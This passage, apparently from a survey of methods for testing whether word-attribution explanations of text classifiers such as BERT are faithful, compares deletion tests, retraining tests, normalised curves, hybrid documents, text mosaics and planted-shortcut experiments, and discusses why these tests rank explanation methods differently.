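Even with trees of equal size, fidelity would be an indirect test of faithfulness. The explanation method only chooses the vocabulary, and CART then learns from BERT's predictions how to use it. A word helps the tree if it occurs in many texts and is associated with a class, whether or not BERT relies on it. If BERT ignores "runtime" but the word always occurs with "short", the tree can still use "runtime" to predict BERT's output. A method that correctly identifies influential but rare words will score poorly, because each word affects only a few texts.

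The experiment therefore needs a control that uses no explanations. Researchers could select the $K$ words most strongly associated with BERT's predicted classes, train the same tree on them and compare its fidelity. If LIME's words did no better than these words, the 94% on YouTube would show only that a few keywords are enough to imitate BERT on this task.

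## Tests that delete words

A more direct way to check an explanation is to delete the words it ranks highest and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those words, its score for the original prediction should fall. These tests need no human annotation and work on any text, and they have become the standard evidence that one explanation method is more faithful than another. However, different tests have ranked different methods first, partly because researchers remove the words in different ways.

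### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

The two most common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $p(x)$ be the classifier's probability for the predicted class of text $x$, and let $r$ be the $k$ words with the highest attribution scores. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the definitions as

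$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its predicted class after deleting the words the explanation ranks highest, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other words, so lower is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on $k$, so researchers average over several values. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which van der Linden and colleagues adapted for global rankings. *A Multilingual Perspective* averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) averages the drop over every step, from one deleted word to all of them. Deleting from the top of the ranking gives average comprehensiveness, and deleting from the bottom gives average sufficiency.

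The three-word classifier from earlier, $f = 0.3c + 0.7\,(a \text{ OR } b)$, outputs 1 for a review containing "superb", "brilliant" and "short". Shapley values rank "superb" and "brilliant" above "short", while leave-one-out ranks "short" first.

| Measure | Shapley ranking | Leave-one-out ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, $k=1$ | 0 | 0.3 | leave-one-out |
| Comprehensiveness, $k=2$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | Shapley |
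| Sufficiency, $k=1$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, $k=2$ | 0.3 | 0 | leave-one-out |
| Average comprehensiveness | 0.57 | 0.53 | Shapley |
| Average sufficiency | 0.53 | 0.57 | Shapley |

The two measures disagree at $k=1$, and both results reverse at $k=2$. The averages slightly favour the Shapley ranking, but a third ranking, "brilliant", "short", "superb", has a better average sufficiency of 0.43. Its first two words alone reproduce the full output. The same ranking has the worst possible average comprehensiveness, because "superb" stays in the text until the last step and keeps the output high. When words can substitute for each other, a single ranking may be unable to score well on both measures.

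### The objection to texts with holes

Deleting the top three words from "Superb, moving film with great music" leaves "film with music", and a sufficiency test might keep only "superb". The classifier learned from whole reviews and may respond unpredictably to such fragments. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, consider it unlikely that a classifier reasons about the damaged sentence as it does about the original. Its output may fall because the sentence is broken, even if the missing words didn't matter. Models can also stay confident after losing most of their input, as in earlier work cited by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*.

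Replacing words with a mask token keeps the text the same length, but a classifier may never have seen that token during fine-tuning. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-sequence token instead.

Random deletion also leaves gaps in the text, so comparing a method with it helps control for the effect of those gaps. This fails when deleting the method's top words disrupts the text more than deleting random words does, for example because the method favors verbs.

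### Retraining after each deletion

One reply is to let the classifier learn from texts with holes. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") from image recognition:

1. Train a classifier and explain its predictions on the whole dataset.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with a mask token.
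3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Explain the new classifier, mask the next 10%, and repeat.

The original ROAR calculated importance scores only once, which is a problem when a text contains the same information twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained classifier still performs well even if the explanation was right to rank "great" first. Recursive ROAR, Madsen and colleagues' version, recalculates the scores after each round of masking, so "liked" can rank first in the next round.

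Their summary score compares a method's performance curve with the curve for random masking. It divides the area between the two by the area between the random curve and the performance on fully masked texts. A score of 100% would mean that the first deletion removed everything useful, and a score of zero or less means that the method did no better than chance. The table gives the scores in per cent for a BiLSTM with attention, then for RoBERTa, an encoder model similar to BERT:

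| Dataset | Attention | Plain gradients | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 30 / – | 3 / 25 | 28 / 17 | 33 / 35 |
| SST film reviews | 16 / – | 8 / 26 | 28 / 19 | 38 / 33 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 37 / – | 19 / 51 | −11 / 41 | −14 / 57 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 67 / – | 57 / 58 | 34 / 53 | 11 / 26 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 8 / – | 1 / 18 | 1 / 9 | 5 / 13 |

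Integrated gradients did best on film reviews with both networks. On SNLI they were the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the BiLSTM. On three synthetic question-answering tasks they came last with both networks, although they needed about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. Some of the differences are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for plain gradients on Diabetes with RoBERTa runs from 38 to 72.

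Attention was the best method for the BiLSTM on five of the eight datasets. Madsen and colleagues used the datasets and BiLSTM design of Jain and Wallace, who had found that attention correlates poorly with gradients. The poor correlation evidently didn't mean that attention missed the useful words.

Retraining on masked texts makes them familiar to the classifier, but it changes what the test measures. Each round uses a new classifier, so the result describes an architecture on a dataset rather than the particular classifier being explained, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. A retrained classifier may start to use a useful word that the original did not use.

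Masking can also leak the label. The explanations in this test are for the correct class, so masking tends to remove "bad" from negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that reviews containing "bad" are positive. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. The test also requires a lot of computation, and they considered it infeasible for SHAP.

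*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the repeated training by fine-tuning the classifier once on texts that include masked tokens. It then masks the top tokens step by step and recalculates the scores each time. A separate check tests whether each masked text still resembles the training data. The result applies to one specific classifier, but only if its developer trained it this way. The paper also argues that methods such as leave-one-out are valid only for classifiers trained this way, because these methods themselves depend on masked texts.

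### Soft deletion

Zhao and Aletras object to hard deletion for a second reason. If two methods choose the same top words but give them different scores, removing those words produces the same result for both. Their alternative removes a part of every word. For a token with attribution score $a_i$ and embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$, they keep each number in the embedding with probability $q$ and set the others to zero:

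$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number in a word's embedding with probability $q = 1 - a_i$, where $a_i$ is the word's score, and soft sufficiency keeps each with probability $q = a_i$. If a BERT embedding has 768 numbers and a word scores 0.25, soft comprehensiveness erases about 192 of them and soft sufficiency keeps about 192.

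One experiment compared the soft and hard versions by diagnosticity, which is how often a measure ranks a real explanation above random scores for the same text. It used BERT-type classifiers on film reviews, news items, biomedical abstracts and reading-comprehension questions. Soft deletion raised diagnosticity from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency.

The improvement is real, but the scores are still poor, since tossing a coin would give 0.5. Ties probably account for some of the low values, because the formulas set any negative drop to zero and a tie doesn't count as a success. Even so, the best of the four measures has only a slight tendency to score real explanations above random ones.

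Switching from hard to soft comprehensiveness also changed which method came first. Integrated gradients beat random scores most often of the five methods by the hard measure but came fourth by the soft one, while DeepLIFT rose from fourth to first. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports the hard and soft versions side by side and divides each by the value for random scores, which makes such reversals easy to see.

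Soft deletion still gives the classifier embeddings it hasn't seen, although an embedding with a quarter of its numbers missing is less damaged than an absent word. The results also depend on the scale of the scores. An explanation that gave every word a score of 1 would be perfect by both soft measures, because the sufficiency test would keep the whole text and the comprehensiveness test would erase all of it. Two methods are therefore comparable only if their scores are on a suitable common scale, and a shared range of 0 to 1 may not be enough.

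### Normalised curves

Edin and colleagues address a different defect, which appears when researchers compare deletion scores across classifiers. Their first example uses two linear classifiers with four words each, weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Ranking words by weight is exactly right for both, but average comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second because the second relies on fewer words.

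Interactions have an even larger effect:

$$f_3 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$$

The best possible average comprehensiveness for the OR classifier $f_3$ is 0.60, and the worst possible for the AND classifier $f_4$ is 0.65, so the worst ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best ranking for $f_3$.

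Their solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion can produce for a given classifier and text, and to rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

For the three-word review, the limits are 0.43 and 0.57. The Shapley ranking gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, and the leave-one-out ranking gets 0.75. Checking every order is feasible only for short texts, since even 12 words have 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders.

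They applied eight explanation methods to twelve publicly available models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The limits differed greatly between models trained for the same task, and normalisation could change which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. They list eleven published papers, including Chen and Ji's, that compare unnormalised scores across models.

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT on human-rights judgments with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The penalty left classification performance unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. They treat this as a loss of faithfulness, but it could also mean that the penalty made LegalBERT spread its reliance over more words. Normalised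 scores would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

Normalisation does little to improve comparisons between methods on one classifier. On a single text, every method has the same limits, so normalising can't change their ranking. The ranking by average score over many texts can change, but only because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range between the limits. The tokens are also still masked, so the objection to texts with missing words still applies.

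A simpler normalisation divides comprehensiveness by the drop in output from removing every token. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) used this version and found that DecompX and ALTI, two methods that trace each token's contribution through a transformer's layers, did best. This normalisation wouldn't have helped with $f_3$ and $f_4$, because removing every token lowers both outputs by 1.

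### The 2020 comparison that gradient methods won

Atanasova and colleagues carried out the comparison that later papers usually start from. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, with five random seeds each, on e-SNLI sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest scores, and measured the classifier's F1 at each step. The area under this curve is small if performance collapses early, so lower is better. The results for BERT include the following:

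| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Plain gradients, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

In the table, the norm is the Euclidean length of a token's vector of values, and the mean is the average of those values. The choice between them matters more than the choice of method. Gradient × input is the best method on e-SNLI and tweets with the norm, but only about as good as random scores with the mean. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between words. It is still surprising that the norm does so well, because it discards the sign. In the toy review "Funny, charming, overlong",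 deleting "overlong" raises the output, so an unsigned ranking that puts this word first should do badly.

On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores for BERT. The test set had only 199 reviews, and the gradient results varied by about nine points between seeds. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, but BERT accepts at most 512. The Shapley result for e-SNLI may be a copying error, because the result and its standard deviation both match the random baseline's to two decimal places.

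The areas aren't comparable across networks, because they depend on how well each network performs before any masking. The LSTM's best area on film reviews was 35.9, far lower than BERT's, but its F1 on the intact reviews was also lower, at 0.57 against BERT's 0.86.

The paper's conclusion that gradient methods are best overall is based on an average of five properties, one of which is faithfulness. Shapley sampling, LIME and leave-one-out did best on another of the five, which is how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence.

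### Six techniques on five encoder models

A later study appears to reverse the result. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared LIME, SHAP, gradient × input, LRP, attention and Grad-CAM (a gradient method from image recognition). They used classifiers ranging from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge. The texts were IMDb reviews and the same kind of tweets that Atanasova and colleagues used. They conclude that LIME did best across several measures and models.

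None of their four measures is a deletion test, so the two studies don't contradict each other. With five models and two datasets, each measure has ten results:

| Measure | What it compares | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | top words and words that three experts marked | LIME in 9 of 10 |
| Robustness | scores before and after a small change to the text | attention in all 10 |
| Consistency | differences in attention and in explanations between retrained copies | attention in all 10 |
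| Contrastivity | explanations for different classes | LRP in 8 of 10, LIME in 2 |

LIME therefore leads mainly in plausibility. It also came second in robustness every time, but a robust explanation can still be wrong.

Attention's consistency of 0.9999 for every model means very little. Consistency measures whether explanations differ between two copies of a model in the same way as their attention weights do, and here the explanations are the attention weights. Attention's robustness is also hard to judge, because robustness is measured as an average difference in raw scores. In a 200-word review, attention weights that sum to 1 average only 0.005, so even large relative changes would look small unless the scores were first put on a common scale.

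### Methods tested by their inventors

Two other papers from 2025 do use deletion tests, and in both the authors' own method wins.

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) takes the activations in every layer of a transformer, which are the vectors it computes for each token, and subtracts the activations for a reference text. The classifier gives this reference almost no probability of the predicted class, so the subtraction should remove features unrelated to that class. The method then weights the difference by gradients and attention. It repeats this with thirty references for each text and averages the best of the resulting sets of scores.

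Contrast-CAT was compared with eleven attention-based, LRP and activation-based methods on BERT, using Amazon, Yelp, SST2 and IMDb reviews. It had the highest AOPC on all four datasets when the top-ranked tokens were deleted first. On Amazon it scored 0.70, and the next-best method scored 0.56. It also did best when the lowest-ranked tokens were deleted first.

The comparison is uneven because Contrast-CAT filters its thirty sets of scores with a version of the test later used to evaluate it. It runs a deletion test on the text and keeps only the sets that produce an unusually large drop in probability. With random references, its AOPC fell to 0.51 on Amazon and was no more than marginally above the best rival's on any dataset, so the choice of references clearly matters. Measuring how much the filter adds would require testing Contrast-CAT without it or giving the rivals the same filter.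 The comparison did not include LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) treats a transformer as a network of pipes. Each pipe's capacity depends on attention weights, their gradients or the product of the two. A word's score is the amount that flows through its position when the total flow is as large as possible. Often several flows reach the same maximum, so the method adds a penalty term to make the solution unique.

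The flow scores are provably Shapley values, but only for a payoff that doesn't depend on the classifier's output when words are missing. The payoff for a set of words is the sum of their individual flows, so each word's Shapley value is simply its flow.

The version with products of attention and gradients had the highest AOPC on four of five datasets, though its lead over integrated gradients was only 0.005 on Amazon reviews and AG News. On Yelp reviews, a variant of LRP had the highest AOPC, at 0.443 against 0.429. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute this to slang and typing errors in the Yelp reviews, but did not test that explanation. Unlike the Contrast-CAT paper, their paper includes the classic methods. Integrated gradients had a higher AOPC than LIME on all five datasets and than Kernel SHAP on four.

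The two papers also show that raw AOPC values can't be compared directly across experiments. Both tested AttCAT, an earlier method that combines activations, gradients and attention, on transformers trained on IMDb, but its AOPC was 0.64 in one paper and 0.37 in the other.

### What ferret and EvalxNLP standardise

Toolkits reduce accidental differences between experiments by running every method on the same classifier and texts with the same code. The Python library ferret offers five attribution methods and six measures for transformer classifiers, along with datasets that include human rationales. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe ferret as the only earlier library with a full set of features for text, but call some of its faithfulness measures inaccurate.

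The EvalxNLP library includes eight explanation methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that drops negative signals). It replaces hard comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the soft versions and adds the area measure of Atanasova and colleagues. Its other measures cover overlap with rationales and how concentrated the scores are on a few words.

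In a demonstration on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP gave the most plausible ones. DeepLIFT's lead was clearest on the soft measures. In Zhao and Aletras's experiments, it had also ranked first on soft comprehensiveness, but last of the five methods on soft sufficiency. A toolkit makes such results easier to repeat, but its designers choose the measures. A user of EvalxNLP who never sees the hard versions won't find out whether another method does better on them.

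### Why the winners differ

| Test | Experiment | Classifier and texts | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, area under the F1 curve | Atanasova and colleagues | BERT, e-SNLI and tweets | gradient × input (norm) |
| The same | Atanasova and colleagues | BERT, film reviews | none clearly better than random |
| Masking and retraining | Madsen and colleagues | BiLSTM, eight datasets | attention on five |
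| The same | Madsen and colleagues | RoBERTa, eight datasets | plain gradients on five, integrated gradients on three |
| Hard comprehensiveness, compared with random scores | Zhao and Aletras | BERT-type models, four datasets | integrated gradients |
| Soft comprehensiveness, compared with random scores | Zhao and Aletras | BERT-type models, four datasets | DeepLIFT |
| Soft measures | Dhaini and colleagues | XLM-RoBERTa, film reviews | DeepLIFT |
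| Deletion, AOPC | Han, Lee and Lee | BERT, four review datasets | Contrast-CAT (own method) |
| Masking, AOPC | Azarkhalili and Libbrecht | transformers, five datasets | attention flow with gradients (own method) on four |
| No deletion test | Mersha and colleagues | five encoder models, film reviews and tweets | LIME on human agreement |

Much of the variation comes from differences in which methods were tested, since no method in the table was included in every experiment. Methods with the same name also differ. In the 2020 results, "gradient × input" means a norm in one row and a signed mean in another, and the two are 20 points apart on e-SNLI.

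How words are deleted can by itself affect the result. This is easiest to see in the two rows from Zhao and Aletras, which have the same classifiers, texts and explanations. The number of deleted words can matter as much. Averages over the top 1–50% of tokens give more weight to the first few words than averages over 10–90%, and in the three-word review, deleting two words instead of one reversed the result.

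But some of the variation remains when the test stays the same. Madsen and colleagues used one procedure throughout, and integrated gradients still went from last place to first on SNLI when they replaced the BiLSTM with RoBERTa. They conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general, and that users should measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

### The advantage of methods that delete words

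Leave-one-out always gets the top score on a comprehensiveness test with $k=1$ if the test removes words in the same way, because it ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the output most, and the test measures that same drop. The score is therefore not evidence that leave-one-out describes the classifier better than other methods do. The search by Edin and colleagues for the highest possible AOPC is the extreme case. It produces a ranking of the words, and if the search is exhaustive, that ranking has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 by construction.

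LIME and Kernel SHAP share this advantage to a lesser degree, because they too use the classifier's outputs on texts with missing words. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju found the same pattern on tabular data, where each way of altering the inputs favoured the methods that alter them similarly. Gradient methods can also benefit. For example, Edin and colleagues used the mask token both as the baseline for integrated gradients and as the replacement in the test.

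The advantage is often too small to decide the result. In Atanasova and colleagues' experiments with BERT, leave-one-out did barely better than random scores on e-SNLI and tweets, and much worse than random on film reviews. One reason may be that it replaced words with zeros while the test used a mask token. Another is that it never removes two words together, whereas the test soon removes dozens. LIME does remove many words together, but it still did worse than integrated gradients on all five datasets that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht used.

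Deletion tests favour methods that themselves delete words, such as LIME, so losing to another method is stronger evidence against LIME than winning is for it. LIME could also lose because it used too few samples. A win needs support from a different kind of test, such as one in which researchers plant a clue in the training data and so know which word the classifier should be using.

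## Tests with a known answer

Researchers who control the data can know in advance which words matter, and can check an explanation without deleting anything. They may join sentences from different classes into one text, or plant a token that decides the label. A planted token can test faithfulness only if the classifier relies on it, and what determines the label may not be what the classifier uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates these two kinds of ground truth for images, tables and time series, and the distinction matters just as much for text.

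### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained five networks on Yelp reviews (positive or negative) and five on 20 Newsgroups. Four of each five were recurrent or partly recurrent, and one was convolutional. The test works as follows:

1. Split the test documents into sentences, shuffle them and join ten at a time.
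2. Classify each hybrid document. Discard it if none of its sentences comes from the predicted class, which happened to 14–20% of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the Yelp ones.
3. Explain the predicted class and find the word with the highest score.
4. Count a hit if that word comes from a document of the predicted class.

They also introduced LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that runs the classifier on random snippets of one to six consecutive words instead of on texts with gaps. For the version of each method that explains the logit, averaging the hit rates over the networks gives the first two columns below:

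| Method | Yelp | 20 Newsgroups | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| LRP | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Gradient × input | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gradient norm | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Random word | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE had the highest score for eight of the ten combinations of network and dataset. High scores are easier to get on Yelp because it has only two classes. Most sentences in a hybrid therefore usually belong to the predicted class, and choosing a word at random scores 0.68.

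The last column comes from a different task, which used unmodified sentences. Four recurrent networks read the start of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. A method scored a hit if it ranked the subject, "link", first. LRP and DeepLIFT did best. LIMSSE did slightly worse than always choosing the word just before the verb (0.67), because a six-word snippet often can't contain both the subject and the end of the phrase. LIMSSE had an advantage on the hybrid documents because short phrases are enough to identify a topic or a sentiment.

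The known answer in hybrid documents is only approximate, since a positive review can contain a complaint. Poerner and colleagues concede that this makes the absolute scores unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds only if the errors affect all methods equally. If a network classifies a hybrid as negative because of a complaint in a positive review, a faithful method points to the complaint and is scored as a miss. Such errors could therefore explain the gap of 0.04 between LIMSSE and DeepLIFT on Yelp, but the gap of 0.40 between LIMSSE and the gradient norm on 20 Newsgroups is too large for that.

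### Textual mosaics

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) uses all the attribution scores instead of only the highest. It combines two or four texts into a mosaic, half of them from a target class and half from other classes, in random order with separator tokens between them. It includes only texts that the classifier labels correctly in isolation, so each is more likely to contain evidence the classifier recognises.

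Scores for the target class should be positive in the target texts and negative in the others. Let $TP$ and $TN$ be the total sizes of these correctly placed scores, and $FP$ and $FN$ the totals of the misplaced positive and negative scores, each divided by the length of its text. Then

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

$TN$ and $FN$ are negative in the published definition, so the denominator could be zero for a perfect explanation. The formula makes sense only with their absolute values.

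The experiments used DistilBERT on SST-2, IMDb and Emotion, a set of tweets with six emotion labels. Random scores would get about 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Mean gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best method overall, although LIME did better on IMDb. The result for Grad-SHAP is odd, because it averages the same kind of gradients as integrated gradients. They increased the number of samples until the scores added up to within 1% of the required total, so a correct total evidently doesn't guarantee that the scores are on the right words. The random noise that Grad-SHAP adds to the embeddings may explain its result.

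Mosaics are also unlike the single reviews and tweets that DistilBERT had learned from. Mariotti and colleagues ran several checks to address this. Integrated gradients scored 0.91 on the trained network but 0.51 on one with random weights, and swapping the order of the texts made no significant difference. They also built mosaics from copies of one sentence and found that its words kept nearly the same ranking in every copy, with an average rank-biased overlap of about 0.9. This shows that position matters little, but not that the sentence would get the same explanation on its own, because the test compares only copies within a mosaic.

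The score measures whether attributions fall in the right text, not on the right word, so a method that put all its positive attributions on "the" in the target texts would get a perfect 1. The score also can't fairly assess the gradient norm, which is never negative. If the texts for and against the target class contain equally influential words, the norm gets about 0.5 even if it identifies every one of them.

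### When the answer describes only the data

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on sentences where they knew exactly which words determined the label. They rewrote 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries in female, male and non-binary versions, for example by changing "she" to "he" or "they", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. An explanation scores well if most of its attribution falls on the changed words. Integrated gradients scored highest on every BERT variant, and LIME and Grad-SHAP were also among the top methods.

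The best score went to a baseline that does not use the classifier. It measures how strongly each word is associated with the label in the data, and no explanation of BERT matched it. A test of faithfulness could not have this result. If BERT has learned to associate "kitchen" with women, a faithful explanation should give "kitchen" a high score, but this test would penalize it. Wilming and colleagues chose this standard because they want to know whether explanations highlight words that are associated with the label. The scores also depended on which layers of BERT they had trained, even when accuracy was nearly the same. Since the classifier and its explanation both changed, the test can't show whether a low score comes from a biased classifier or a bad explanation.

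### Checking that the classifier uses a planted clue

*AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a known correlation between a feature and the label doesn't guarantee that a network uses the feature. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a trained network whose decision surface disagrees with the importance scores built into its data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in an earlier image test. The test's designers had given dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, but a network trained on the same images could also classify them from the animal alone.

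Zhou and colleagues make the input uninformative apart from a planted clue. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then insert a clue that matches the new label. In a two-class task, a classifier that ignores the clue can't have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ the limit is 50%, so a classifier with 97% accuracy must be using the clue.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, apply the same logic to text. They plant invented tokens, here called tok0 and tok1, according to one of three rules:

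| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | tok0 means label 0, and tok1 means label 1 |
| Token in context | the same, but only if a third invented token is also present |
| Ordered pair | both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label |

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as ratings like "3 out of 10" in film reviews. The procedure is as follows:

1. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
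2. For the two-token rules, also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels. The classifier then can't rely on one token alone or treat every text with an invented token as a special case.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Explain the predictions of the classifier trained on mixed data, and check whether the planted tokens rank first.

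The argument depends on step 4, where the label is independent of everything in the test texts except the planted tokens. The classifiers trained on original data got 50% right, so nothing else in the texts helped. Those trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% right on every test set, so they must have followed the tokens almost every time, including in the roughly half of the texts whose own content pointed to the other label. Their accuracy on the unmodified test data fell by no more than 0.6 points on average for any dataset and network, so they had also learned the original task.

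Zhou and colleagues warn that a classifier can also use the absence of a clue. If only positive texts contained a token, the classifier could treat its absence as evidence for "negative", and a list of scores for the words in a text couldn't show this. The mixed data largely prevent this problem, because texts without planted tokens have both labels.

Even if the shortcut tokens decide the prediction, a word such as "superb" could still contribute when it supports the same label. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

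### How the ranking changes with shortcut, network and settings

Bastings and colleagues planted the shortcuts in SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM. Their main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens among the top $k$, where $k$ is 1 for a single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. Averaged over the three datasets, it comes to:

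| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
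| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

In the gradient rows, the methods explain the logit. LIME replaces removed words with the unknown-word token. On the LSTM, random rankings had a precision of at most 0.10 on every dataset.

For BERT, the gradient norm did best overall, and LIME matched it only on single tokens. For the LSTM, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME all found single tokens perfectly, but the gradient norm found only about half of the planted tokens when there were two. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

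How a gradient vector is reduced to one number matters more than most choices of method, as in the deletion test by Atanasova and colleagues. On BERT, the norm and the mean of the same gradients differ in average precision by more than 0.5 for every shortcut. Positive and negative values can cancel in a mean but not in a norm. TextFocus also used the mean, so its chance-level result for gradients is not evidence about the norm.

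Bastings and colleagues believe that using the mean gradient also explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only 12–13% of single planted tokens in SST-2. It can't be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues found 41% when they tested the mean gradient themselves.

Other settings mattered for particular methods:

- For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline was decisive. Precision for single tokens in IMDb was 0.99 with the mask token, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.
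- Explaining the probability instead of the logit hardly affected plain gradients or gradient × input. It lowered integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.70 to 0.28 for single tokens in the toxicity data.
- LIME improved when the number of altered texts rose from 100 to 1,000, but little after that. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than using the mask token, perhaps because fine-tuning had included only the unknown-word token.

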